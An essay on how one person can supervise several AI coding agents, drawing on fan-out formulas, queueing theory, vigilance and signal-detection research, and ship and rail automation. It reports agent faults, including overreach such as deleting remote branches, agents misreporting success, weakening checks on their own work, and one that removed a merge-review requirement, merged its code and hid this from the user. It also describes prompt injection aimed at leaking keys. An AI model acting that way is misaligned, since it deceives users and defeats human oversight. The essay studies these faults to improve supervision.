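# What one person supervising many AI agents can catch, and when automatic safeguards must take over

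## The supervisor's task and the faults there are to catch

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files or using websites. Software developers were the first to use agents at scale, and many now run several at once. A developer who does this becomes a supervisor, responsible for noticing and stopping faults in the agents' work. Train drivers and ships' officers have done this kind of job for decades, overseeing equipment that nearly always works. It is an open question how much of the job one person can do when supervising a handful of AI agents, and which parts must be left to automatic safeguards that act without waiting for anyone.

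A developer building a small video game with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, might see a screen like the sample in the documentation page *Manage multiple agents with agent view*. It shows seven sessions, one per line, with six more collapsed at the bottom. One session is waiting for the developer to decide whether the character gets a double jump or a wall climb. Another is adding collision checks. A playtesting session is on its twelfth run, with all checkpoints cleared, and the line for a finished session lists the title screen's menu, options and credits as done.

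The list doesn't show the commands the agents have run or the files they have changed, and it has no rows for subagents, the helpers that a session starts for itself. A small AI model periodically condenses each session's output into its line, so a working row gives the agent's own account of what it is doing. According to the later version of the page, Anthropic's *agent view*, a session triggers a notification when it starts to need input, finishes or fails. An agent can delete the wrong folder without triggering a notification, and its row will look like any other working row.

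Most people run fewer than thirteen sessions. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers at a Microsoft research group who were used to parallel sessions, and eight said they usually ran three at once. The signals they most reliably missed were errors and questions from an agent, which were also the ones that needed an immediate response. Supervisors can't solve this by reading everything, because even one agent writes six to nine times as fast as a person reads. Long and colleagues cite measurements of 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) a second for coding agents and about 5 for an adult reader.

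### Where a person can step in

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model running in a loop, where it plans a step, acts, observes the result and starts again. Ordinary software around the model turns its text into actions and can include checkpoints where the loop stops for approval.

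A supervisor therefore has four ways to catch faults. The first is to answer approval prompts, which are requests that pause an agent until a person allows or refuses one action. The second is to watch the agent work and interrupt it. The third is to do something else and wait for an alarm, which includes any escalation, where an agent or an automatic check passes a decision to a person. The fourth is to check the finished work.

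People shift between these as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions, reports that Claude Code users with around 10 sessions interrupt the agent in 5% of turns, where a turn is the agent's work between a person's message and its next stop. More experienced users let more actions run without approval but interrupt in around 9% of turns. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible, but people often interrupt for reasons other than catching a fault. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came because the agent was slow, hanging or excessive, and 7% came because the person had enough help to carry on alone.

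Some oversight also happens before the agent starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers, traces oversight back to configuration and planning, and describes it overall as improvised practices that are still changing.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A fault is an agent action or report that the supervisor would have stopped or corrected if they had known all the facts. The definition depends on the supervisor's wishes because the same command can be a fault in one case and routine housekeeping in another. For example, deleting a branch of code is a fault only if the developer meant to keep it.

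Stopping a fault is a hit, letting one through is a miss, and stopping a harmless action is a false alarm. Suppose some agents take 1,000 actions, ten of which are faults, and the supervisor catches 80% of the faults but wrongly stops 10% of everything else. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Supervisor stops it | Supervisor lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| 10 faults | 8 hits | 2 misses |
| 990 harmless actions | 99 false alarms | 891 correct passes |

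The supervisor has made 107 stops to catch eight faults. The base rate, meaning the share of all actions that are faults, is 1% here. If the agents improve until it is 0.1%, the same ten faults are spread among 10,000 actions. A supervisor of unchanged skill still catches eight, but raises 999 false alarms, and fewer than one stop in a hundred is justified. As agents improve, each check looks more like a waste of time, even though the supervisor still misses two faults. An 80% catch rate is also generous, since 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in the experiment behind Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

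Railways have long used different kinds of device to help train drivers. A vigilance check tests whether the operator is responsive. If the driver makes no input for a set time, an alerter sounds, then brakes the train. An alarm reports a condition and leaves the response to a person, like the horn that sounds in some cabs as the train nears a signal at caution. An interlock prevents a dangerous act whether or not anyone responds. For example, automatic train protection brakes a train that exceeds its permitted speed.

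In practice, an approval prompt is closer to an alarm than an interlock. The agent can't go on until somebody answers, but catching a fault still depends on how that person responds. Users accept 93% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

### The kinds of fault

Anthropic sorts dangerous actions by the reason an agent takes them. The past cases it quotes from its internal incident log are all examples of overreach, where the agent tries to help but takes more initiative than the person intended. Agents deleted remote branches after misinterpreting an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to run migrations on a live database. Overreach is hard to spot because it resembles good problem-solving. An agent that hits a login error and searches configuration files for another credential is doing what a resourceful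 colleague might do, until the credential turns out to belong to a different job.

In an honest mistake about consequences, by contrast, the agent has the facts wrong. It mistakes a shared resource for a test copy, or somebody else's branch for its own. Some faults are hard to classify as one kind or the other. When a user typed "cancel my job", one agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though that job could have been another person's.

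An attacker can also plant instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads. For example, the text might tell the agent to send the project's secret keys to some address "for validation". This is called prompt injection, and an agent that complies does the attacker's task with the user's permissions.

The last possible cause is that the agent is pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it had not seen this in practice, but that was before AI companies published their incident reports in autumn 2026. The cause matters less when the supervisor is deciding whether to allow an action, because the defence against every cause is to block the action.

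False reports of success don't fit that scheme, because there is no action to block. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A developer told an agent to re-verify a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place and the whole chain worked. When the developer tried the feature, it gave a database error because a required column did not exist. On the game developer's screen, a session like that could be listed under "Completed", in green.

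### How often developers meet them

Tang and colleagues collected 20,574 real coding sessions from 1,639 software projects and had an AI model find every episode in which the developer visibly corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass discarded nearly half the candidates for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two people checked 200 of those and judged 93% genuine. Another model pass then labelled each episode by what had gone wrong.

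| What the agent did | All episodes | Episodes in command-line sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit rule from the developer | 38% | 49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% | 24% |
| Misreported its own work | 23% | 27% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% | 8% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 12% | 9% |
| Went beyond the request | 10% | 8% |
| Ran a malformed command | 3% | 4% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because one episode can carry several labels. Command-line sessions are probably the better guide to supervising several agents, since people tend to delegate larger pieces of work there. In those sessions, broken rules and false reports are far more common than bad code. The overall rate of trouble per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but the shares of those two faults rose. This shift is unhelpful for a supervisor because a test suite will often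 expose faulty code, while catching a broken instruction or a false report usually takes somebody who remembers the instruction or doubts the report.

In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm was wasted effort and lost trust, and in another 8.4% the agent damaged something that was easy to restore. The damage was hard to reverse in only 11 episodes, and in five of those it was outside the project. In one of the 11, an agent's changes to a login system destroyed existing user data, and its later changes risked doing so again.

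However, these figures are a better measure of what supervisors find than of what agents do, because an episode counts only if the developer noticed the fault, sometimes late, and objected in writing. The 16,118 episodes therefore exclude faults that developers missed or fixed by hand without comment. The labels also include nothing for planted instructions or for goals of the agent's own, and developers can't object to those they never detect.

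It does allow a rough guess at the base rate. The sessions average about 0.8 visible episodes each. Some of them come from *SWE-chat* (2026), a public dataset of coding-agent sessions. Tang and colleagues report that it holds more than 355,000 tool calls (single actions such as a command or a file edit) across 6,000 sessions, or about 59 per session. That works out to roughly one visible fault per 75 actions. The two averages come from different mixes of sessions and an episode can span several actions, so the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or three. Still, it is close to the 1% in the invented table, and it doesn't include faults that nobody noticed.

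A separate analysis of 8,600 transcripts did not depend on the developer's reaction. An AI judge read each transcript for overselling (claiming more success or more checking than the record supports) and for an agent weakening the checks on its own work. Cases counted as severe if they were flagrant or had serious consequences. The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe weakening of checks in 1.9%. The two studies are not independent, because both use SWE-chat. Almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks also came from a single user, whose sessions contained unusually explicit review rules for an agent to break, so the 1.9% could be quite different in another sample.

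### What trains and ships can and can't teach

Agents have a short history, and much of what is known about their failures comes from the companies that sell them. Unlike this field, railways and shipping have had people in charge of reliable automation for generations, and have official investigators who reconstruct accidents in detail, including what the driver or watchkeeper was doing beforehand. Their evidence about human supervisors applies fairly well to agents, because a person who watches a dependable system for hours is in much the same position on a ship's bridge as at a desk.

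Automatic safeguards carry over less well to AI agents. Because a train runs on a track, it can do only a few dangerous things, such as going too fast, passing a signal at danger, or moving when something is in the way. An engineer can write down the permitted speed for each stretch of line and build a device that compares it with the actual speed. A ship can move more freely, but its main dangers are still collision and grounding. An agent with a command line can do almost anything the computer can. Anthropic's default list for Claude Code has more than twenty rules about what to block, from mass deletion of cloud storage to switching off logs. Many of them depend on whether the user authorised the particular act, which a device can't measure as it can measure speed.

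Most of an agent's actions can be undone, unlike a train collision, so checking afterwards is far more useful with agents than with trains. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents built on its models, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, though that is still about 8,000 actions.

But unlike a train, which cannot disconnect its own brakes, an agent can remove its own safeguards. One agent in the 8,600 transcripts wanted to merge its code into a project's main branch, but merging required a review by someone else. The agent removed the requirement, merged the code and then put the requirement back. It told the user only that it was merging now.

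## How many agents one person can attend to

A supervisor can catch faults only in the agents they check, so it matters how many they are running. Robotics researchers use "fan-out" to mean the number of robots, or now agents, that one person can keep usefully working. They had a formula for it long before people ran several coding agents at once, and it carries over well because it needs only two lengths of time.

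### The formula

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich describe how a robot gradually becomes less effective when its operator stops paying attention to it. Neglect time is how long the robot can run before its effectiveness drops below an acceptable minimum, and interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it going again. For a coding agent, neglect time usually ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or gets stuck. Interaction time covers working out how far the agent has got, deciding what it should do next and typing the instruction.

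Suppose an agent runs for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention. Each cycle lasts 12 minutes and uses 2 minutes of the person's time, so one agent takes up a sixth of the person. Fan-out is the inverse of that fraction:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = (10 + 2) / 2 = 6

While one agent runs for 10 minutes, the person can spend 2 minutes on each of five others and return to the first just as it stops.

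More autonomy doesn't always raise fan-out, because a more independent machine may need longer instructions. An agent that runs for an hour after a 40-minute briefing has a fan-out of only 2.5. Fan-out is also a poor guide to how much work gets done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot's neglect time goes up if you just slow it down. Conversely, if a new AI model does the 10-minute job in 5 minutes, fan-out drops from 6 to 3.5, but the person still starts a new piece of work every 2 minutes, or 30 an hour.

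Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the formula in 2004 with simulated robots searching mazes for targets. Eight people at a time raced for cash prizes, with 18 robots each, and the researchers counted how many robots were moving on average. (They added the prizes because some earlier volunteers had taken the money without really trying.)

| Type of robot | Fan-out in a maze with 35% obstacles | Fan-out in a maze with 22% obstacles |
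|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a path around nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 |

The same people with the same controls could run about six times as many robots in the best case as in the worst. When Olsen and Wood lowered the screen's resolution, so that people had to scroll around the maze, fan-out (the number of robots one person could run at once) fell from 5.1 to 4.0 for the planning robots. Making the bouncing robots five times as fast cut their fan-out from 4.4 to 1.6.

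The formula treats interaction time as fixed, but it probably grows with the number of machines. Olsen and Wood divide it into looking over all the robots to choose one, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. Choosing and recalling take longer when there are more robots, so adding a sixth agent also increases the time each of the other five takes. One developer interviewed by Long and colleagues would concentrate on one window, then forget what they had told the agent in another.

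Neglect time also depends partly on the person. Olsen and Wood first measured it by leaving robots alone until they got stuck, which consistently gave figures that were too high. In actual use, operators stepped in earlier because they saw a dead end coming or didn't trust the robot to get around an obstacle. With AI agents, I would worry more about figures that are too low.

Someone who trusts an agent too much will leave it alone for longer and have time to run more agents, so the formula will give a higher fan-out.

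### Waiting for attention

The six-agent schedule works only if the agents stop one after another at regular intervals. In practice they stop at irregular times, and if three need help at once, two have to wait. Queueing theory has a standard model for this, originally for a mechanic who looks after several machines. The table applies it to the same agents, assuming that run and intervention times vary randomly around their averages of 10 and 2 minutes.

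| Agents | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait for attention | Agents running at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 0.3 minutes | 1.6 |
| 4 | 60% | 1.3 minutes | 3.0 |
| 5 | 72% | 2.0 minutes | 3.6 |
| 6 | 81% | 2.8 minutes | 4.0 |
| 8 | 93% | 5.2 minutes | 4.6 |
| 10 | 98% | 8.4 minutes | 4.9 |

Going from four agents to eight quadruples the time an agent waits for the person but raises the average number running by less than two. That average never exceeds five, no matter how many more agents the person starts.

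Even six agents are probably too many. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the table, operators pass that threshold at five agents. A simulation by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo also suggests that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

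The table's estimates are also optimistic because they leave out any delay between the person becoming free and turning to a waiting agent. To test what people do in practice, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones on a bombing mission. The drones flew themselves, and the operator adjusted routes and schedules when something unexpected happened. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven unexpected events and one with 13.

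Drones that needed help while the operator was dealing with another drone waited an average of 35 seconds. When the operator was free but hadn't realised that a drone needed help, the average wait was 264 seconds. These unnoticed waits made up 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Sometimes the operator had forgotten a drone that was circling over its target. In other cases, a drone flew into a danger zone and the operator didn't redirect it.

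Cummings and Mitchell add these delays to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the 10-minute agent waits an average of 3 minutes for its 2 minutes of attention, fan-out is 3 instead of 6. In the drone experiment, waiting reduced the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The reduction was 36% with the most automated version, which armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another version highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. Its users concentrated so much on perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

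Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. But developers describe the same problem with AI agents. Long and colleagues surveyed 16 developers, and 11 said they missed changes in an agent's status. Notifications can shorten these waits, but they also give the person more alarms to answer.

Ratios of people to machines vary too much to carry over from one job to another. Cummings and Mitchell found simulation studies in which one operator controlled from one to 12 aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, a paper in NASA's archive, considers groups of remote pilots who share a larger number of aircraft. Sharing should shorten the queue of aircraft waiting for attention, since a second pilot may be free when the first is busy, but whoever takes over an aircraft has to find out what it was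 doing.

### How many coding agents people run

Neglect times for coding agents vary widely. Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping, according to Anthropic data reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The longest 0.1% of runs lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes in October 2025. If each stop takes 2 minutes to deal with, fan-out is more than 23 for a 45-minute run but only 1.4 for the median run, which leaves hardly any time to use a second agent. These figures predate the current AI models, and typical runs may well be longer now.

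The developers Long and colleagues interviewed in June 2026 typically ran about three sessions at once. Some had run up to eight, and one described giving small, isolated jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. The developers started extra sessions mainly to fill time they would otherwise have spent waiting, and they estimated that 45% of their coding now involved several sessions at once.

These were enthusiasts, recruited because they worked this way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, and sorts each by its main activity. Only 5% of sessions were mainly for testing code or for orchestrating other agents or automated pipelines. This suggests that few people were using one agent mainly to manage others. It doesn't show how many people ran agents in parallel, because three ordinary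 sessions run side by side would be counted as three separate sessions of ordinary work.

The work itself can also limit how many agents one person can use. The formula assumes the machines are independent, but two agents may need to edit the same file. Eleven of the 14 developers split up their code and tasks to avoid this. One who had let agents overlap found that reconciling their changes took longer than doing the jobs one after another would have. Olsen and Wood had a similar problem when they started all their robots in the same corner of the maze, where they didn't have enough room to work.

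### How much of the work a person can read

Fan-out measures whether agents stay productive, not whether a person catches their faults. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that looks effective because it is rapidly approaching its target, until it has to back out of a dead end. A coding agent that has misunderstood its instructions can look just as effective for an hour, and it rates highly on fan-out because it needs so little attention.

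Somebody has to look at the work to catch such a fault, but even one agent writes much faster than a person reads. Someone who did nothing else could read only 4% to 5% of the output of three agents writing at once, and 2% to 3% of the output of six. Those percentages assume ordinary prose, read at 238 words a minute. For code, Long and colleagues cite an estimate that agents write 140 to 200 lines a minute and a focused person reads 20 to 40.

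Agents spend some of their time waiting for commands to run and for people to answer, so the total amount of text is a fairer test. Anthropic found that each prompt led to an average of about 10 actions and 2,400 words of output, which would take 10 minutes to read. Sessions where the user seemed to be an expert produced 3,200 words per prompt, compared with about 600 for novices, so the people best able to judge the work have the most to read per prompt.

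Whole sessions are much longer. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) released records of about 4,300 sessions from their own daily use of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *TokTier* (2026) puts the total output of these sessions at 186.9 million tokens, or nearly 44,000 per session. Reading an average session in full would take about 2 hours and 20 minutes. A few very long sessions may have raised the average, and much of the text is probably routine. Even so, nobody running several sessions a day will read them all.

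The formula can include reading time. Suppose the 10-minute agent writes 2,400 words per run, and the supervisor spends 10 minutes reading them all before the usual 2-minute reply. Interaction time rises to 12 minutes and fan-out falls from 6 to 1.8. A supervisor who keeps six agents going has only 2 minutes for each run, so even if replying took no time, they would leave at least four-fifths of the output unread, whether or not they meant to.

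In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) argues that overseeing agents means allocating attention, whereas overseeing conventional software means giving it commands. That seems right, and the hard part is knowing which part of the agents' work to read. Many developers rely on summaries and notes that the agents write. One developer interviewed by Long and colleagues read plenty of them but said, "I'm not looking at code."

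### A test of better tools

If attention is the bottleneck, a better interface should help. Long and colleagues built one, ParallelPilot, that runs alongside a developer's usual tools. Before the agents start, it identifies which tasks depend on each other or touch the same file, and proposes how to divide them up. It then logs each session and shows them all on a dashboard, where a card blinks if its agent asks a question, hits an error or stalls.

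Sixteen developers tried ParallelPilot in August 2026. Each worked on two small projects, one with the tool and one without it, for up to 20 minutes each. The researchers varied the order and which project was done with the tool. The projects, a dating app and a shopping app, each had six tickets, or separate pieces of work with stated requirements. The developers rated their own experience on a scale of 1 to 7.

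| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control of the agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Interventions succeeded in redirecting the agent (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

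Developers worked 63% faster with the tool and ran about one more agent at their peak. Noticing also improved greatly, and this improvement is the most relevant to the unnoticed waiting in the drone experiment. The small rises in control and successful intervention were not statistically significant. With only 16 people, the test could have missed a modest real improvement, but it would probably have detected one as large as the improvement in noticing.

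The gain in speed is probably real, at least for short jobs. Most of the eight developers who used ParallelPilot first said they applied what they had learned from it when they worked without it, which would tend to narrow the gap. Fourteen of the 16 finished all six tickets with the tool, so some could have done more if given more tickets. But nearly all the developers were fairly new to running agents in parallel, and 20 minutes is too short to show whether people forget what they asked an agent to do hours earlier. The test also can't separate the dashboard's effect from the planning's, and a clear division of the work might account for much of the gain.

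Some developers felt that the ParallelPilot dashboard had made them worse supervisors. Two said that switching between windows, as they normally did, forced them to work out again what each agent was doing, which helped them remember it. With the dashboard they did this less. Another noticed that they tended to keep moving forward instead of inspecting the work or asking follow-up questions, and one who preferred working without the dashboard said they had ended up "not thinking as hard". When Long and colleagues asked which setup made the agents' output easier to verify, nine developers saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it.

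The researchers checked that the reported tickets matched real changes in the code, but they neither required the developers to review that code nor measured how well the developers verified it. The extra tickets could have contained more or fewer faults than the others.

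## Why people miss rare faults while watching

A supervisor can look straight at a fault and still miss it, even when a better dashboard has shown them which agent to look at. Psychologists have studied this since the Second World War, first with radar operators and later with pilots, radiologists and airport screeners. People miss more when they have been watching for a long time, when what they are looking for is rare, and when a machine that usually works is doing the job for them. Someone supervising AI agents often faces all three conditions at once.

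### Watching for a long time

In 1943 the Royal Air Force wanted to know why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory imitation of their job. A clock hand moved around a blank face in small jumps, one per second, and the observer had to report any double jump. There were 12 of these in each half hour, among about 1,800 ordinary jumps, so fewer than 1% of the jumps were double.

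In results Mackworth published in 1948, observers caught about 84% of the double jumps in the first half hour of a two-hour watch, 74% in the second and 72% in the last. Psychologists call this fall in detection as a person keeps watching for rare events the vigilance decrement. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that most later studies have also found a steep early drop followed by a slower one. The curve describes groups, though, and individuals rarely follow it closely.

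Mackworth could reduce or remove the vigilance decrement with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on how the observer was doing. Klein and Feltmate (2025) note in *The vigilance decrement*, their review of 75 years of this research, that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Telling developers to watch their agents more carefully probably won't help either.

A double jump in the clock test is over in a second, while an agent's command usually stays in a log. The psychologist Donald Broadbent reviewed the field in the 1970s and concluded that detection doesn't fall over time if the signals stay in view. This is more reassuring for someone reading a log at their own pace than for someone watching the output of several agents scroll past.

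### Less able or more cautious?

An observer may catch fewer faults because they have become worse at telling faults from harmless actions, or because they can still tell them apart as well as before but are more reluctant to report a fault. Signal detection theory distinguishes these two causes.

The theory assumes that every action gives the observer some impression of how suspicious it is. Faults look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, because some harmless actions look alarming and some faults look routine. If both groups follow bell curves of the same width, two numbers describe the observer. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how suspicious an action must look before the observer reports it, measured from the midpoint between the averages. Then:

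hit rate = Φ(d'/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The table applies the formulas to an observer with a d' of 2 who sees 1,000 actions, ten of which are faults.

| Criterion c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Faults caught, out of 10 | Harmless actions stopped, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 16% | 8.4 | 157 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.3% | 5.0 | 23 |
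| 2 | 16% | 0.1% | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The observer can tell faults from harmless actions equally well in every row, yet misses 84% of the faults when the criterion is 2.

They also make the fewest mistakes that way. Adding misses and false alarms together gives about 10 mistakes with a criterion of 2, compared with 28 at 1 and 159 at 0. In general, the criterion that minimises the total cost of mistakes is

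c = ln(odds against a fault × cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) / d'

where ln is the natural logarithm. With odds of 99 to 1 and equal costs, the best criterion is 2.3. It falls to 0 only if a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm. If agents improve until one action in 1,000 is a fault, the best criterion with equal costs rises to about 3.5, and the observer catches fewer than one fault in a hundred. So a supervisor who lets nearly everything through may be responding sensibly to the odds, but treating a deleted database as no worse than an unnecessary interruption.

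Psychologists have argued since 1963 about which of the two numbers changes during a long watch. Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers became more cautious, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that they lost sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1995 meta-analysis that seemed to settle the matter. Sensitivity fell in the great majority of its 138 experimental conditions, which came from 42 studies.

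However, observers in many of these experiments raise almost no false alarms. If they become more cautious, their hit rate drops but their false-alarm rate can barely fall, so the formulas show a loss of sensitivity that hasn't happened. Thomson and colleagues demonstrated this by asking people to spot words for four-legged animals. For one group, they added near misses, such as words for animals without four legs. Sensitivity appeared to fall when they counted every response, but not when they compared only the four-legged animals with the near misses. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored much of the earlier evidence.

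People may also miss faults because they stop looking for a while. Suppose the observer with a d' of 2 and a criterion of 0 daydreams through 30% of the actions. They will catch 59% of the faults and raise false alarms on 11% of the harmless actions. Those rates give a d' of 1.4 and a criterion of 0.5, as if the person had become less able to detect faults and more reluctant to report them. When other researchers reanalysed a large online and laboratory dataset to allow for such lapses, they found evidence for lapses in place of the earlier evidence for lost sensitivity.

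Sensitivity probably does fall in some tasks, as Klein and Feltmate still think, but caution and lapses seem to account for much of the decrement. The remedy depends on the cause. A supervisor who has become too cautious can be asked to report more doubtful cases, but that won't help one who isn't looking.

### When faults are rare

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In the clock test the signal is gone in a second, but the effect occurs even when people can look for as long as they like, as a radiologist can with an X-ray. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among pictures of other objects on cluttered backgrounds. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

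Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether experts miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Over nine months they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a large hospital. They added them slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session, knowing they were in a study.

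| | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work, about 1% cancers | 30% | 20% |
| Study session, 50% cancers | 12% | 27% |

Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the study session. The signal detection formulas give a criterion of 0.2 in the clinic and −0.3 in the session, so the radiologists were less willing to report a possible cancer when cancer was rare. Their d' was also lower in the clinic, at 1.4 compared with 1.8. The difference in d' could be due to chance, given the small number of cases, or to some other difference between a working day and an experiment. Evans and colleagues had to compare the clinic with an experiment, because radiologists would have noticed if half of their real patients had cancer.

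When targets are rare, people mainly become more reluctant to report them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that people's criterion, the amount of evidence they need before reporting a target, was stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations when targets were rare. There was no reliable change in sensitivity, their ability to tell targets from non-targets. The true shift in criterion may be smaller, since small studies tended to report larger effects, which can be a sign that weaker results went unpublished. More than half of the eligible comparisons also lacked usable data.

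The shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. If targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and start counting milder cases as targets when real ones become rarer. Supervisors of AI agents are seldom told whether each decision was right, so the laboratory figures may be too pessimistic for them. But they might learn much the same lesson from seeing an agent carry on without visible trouble.

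*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation. Its 60 participants each did 1,420 searches for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. If this holds up, some of what looks like caution is inattention. But the finding relies on self-reports, and a target that appears in one search in ten is far more common than most serious faults.

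People also seem more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. In an airport-security game with 78 kinds of illegal item, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A supervisor could therefore learn to catch common faults, such as broken formatting rules, and still miss a destructive command. The earlier figures from Tang and colleagues' coding sessions imply that visible faults that cause hard-to-reverse damage occur only about once in 110,000 actions.

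Not every study finds the effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Where the effect does occur, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it as particularly hard to remove. One approach that has worked in the laboratory is to interrupt long stretches of searches in which targets are rare with short bursts in which they are common and people get feedback. For a while afterward, people remain more willing to report a target.

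### When the machine usually works

Mackworth's observers did all the detecting themselves, whereas a supervisor of AI agents checks work that is mostly right. This creates a further problem called automation complacency, in which people check a system less because it has usually worked. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the first experimental evidence for it in 1993. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a 1992 US Navy report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

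Twenty-four adults used a simple flight simulator, where they manually kept a target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks. Meanwhile, an automatic system monitored four temperature and pressure gauges and corrected any that drifted. There were 16 such malfunctions every 10 minutes. If the system missed one, the person had 10 seconds to notice the drifting pointer and press a key.

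For half the participants, the automatic system was equally reliable throughout, catching 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for some people and nine for others. For the other half, it alternated between those two levels every 10 minutes. Everyone did 12 blocks over four sessions.

At first, the two groups were about equally good at catching what the system missed, but a gap appeared after about 20 minutes. People with the variable system soon caught more than 80% of its failures. Those with the constant system kept missing far more, and it made no significant difference whether their system caught 14 malfunctions or nine. So people checked less when the system behaved consistently, even if it consistently missed almost half the malfunctions. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the system off. The group that had used the constant system improved but never caught up with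 the other group.

People detected failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. Complacency therefore seems to depend on having something else to do. The researchers had told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel while also supervising the automatic system, so some neglect of the gauges was a reasonable way to follow instructions. But the instructions don't explain why one group neglected the gauges much more than the other, since both groups heard the same ones.

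Supervising several agents is much closer to the version of the experiment with competing tasks, because checking one agent means not watching the others. Even the more reliable automatic system in the experiment failed one time in eight, far more often than agents appear to. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that complacency could still limit performance when automation is between 99% and 100% reliable, though they didn't test this.

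### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995, with 1,509 people aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board later reconstructed the voyage.

Within about an hour of departure, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose. Without satellite signals, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its compass heading and speed through the water. These estimates did not account for wind or current, which gradually pushed the ship west of its route. The autopilot continued to steer by the receiver's incorrect positions.

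To guard against bad GPS data, the autopilot made its own dead-reckoning estimate of position and would sound an alarm if the GPS position differed too much from it. But both positions now came from the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed.

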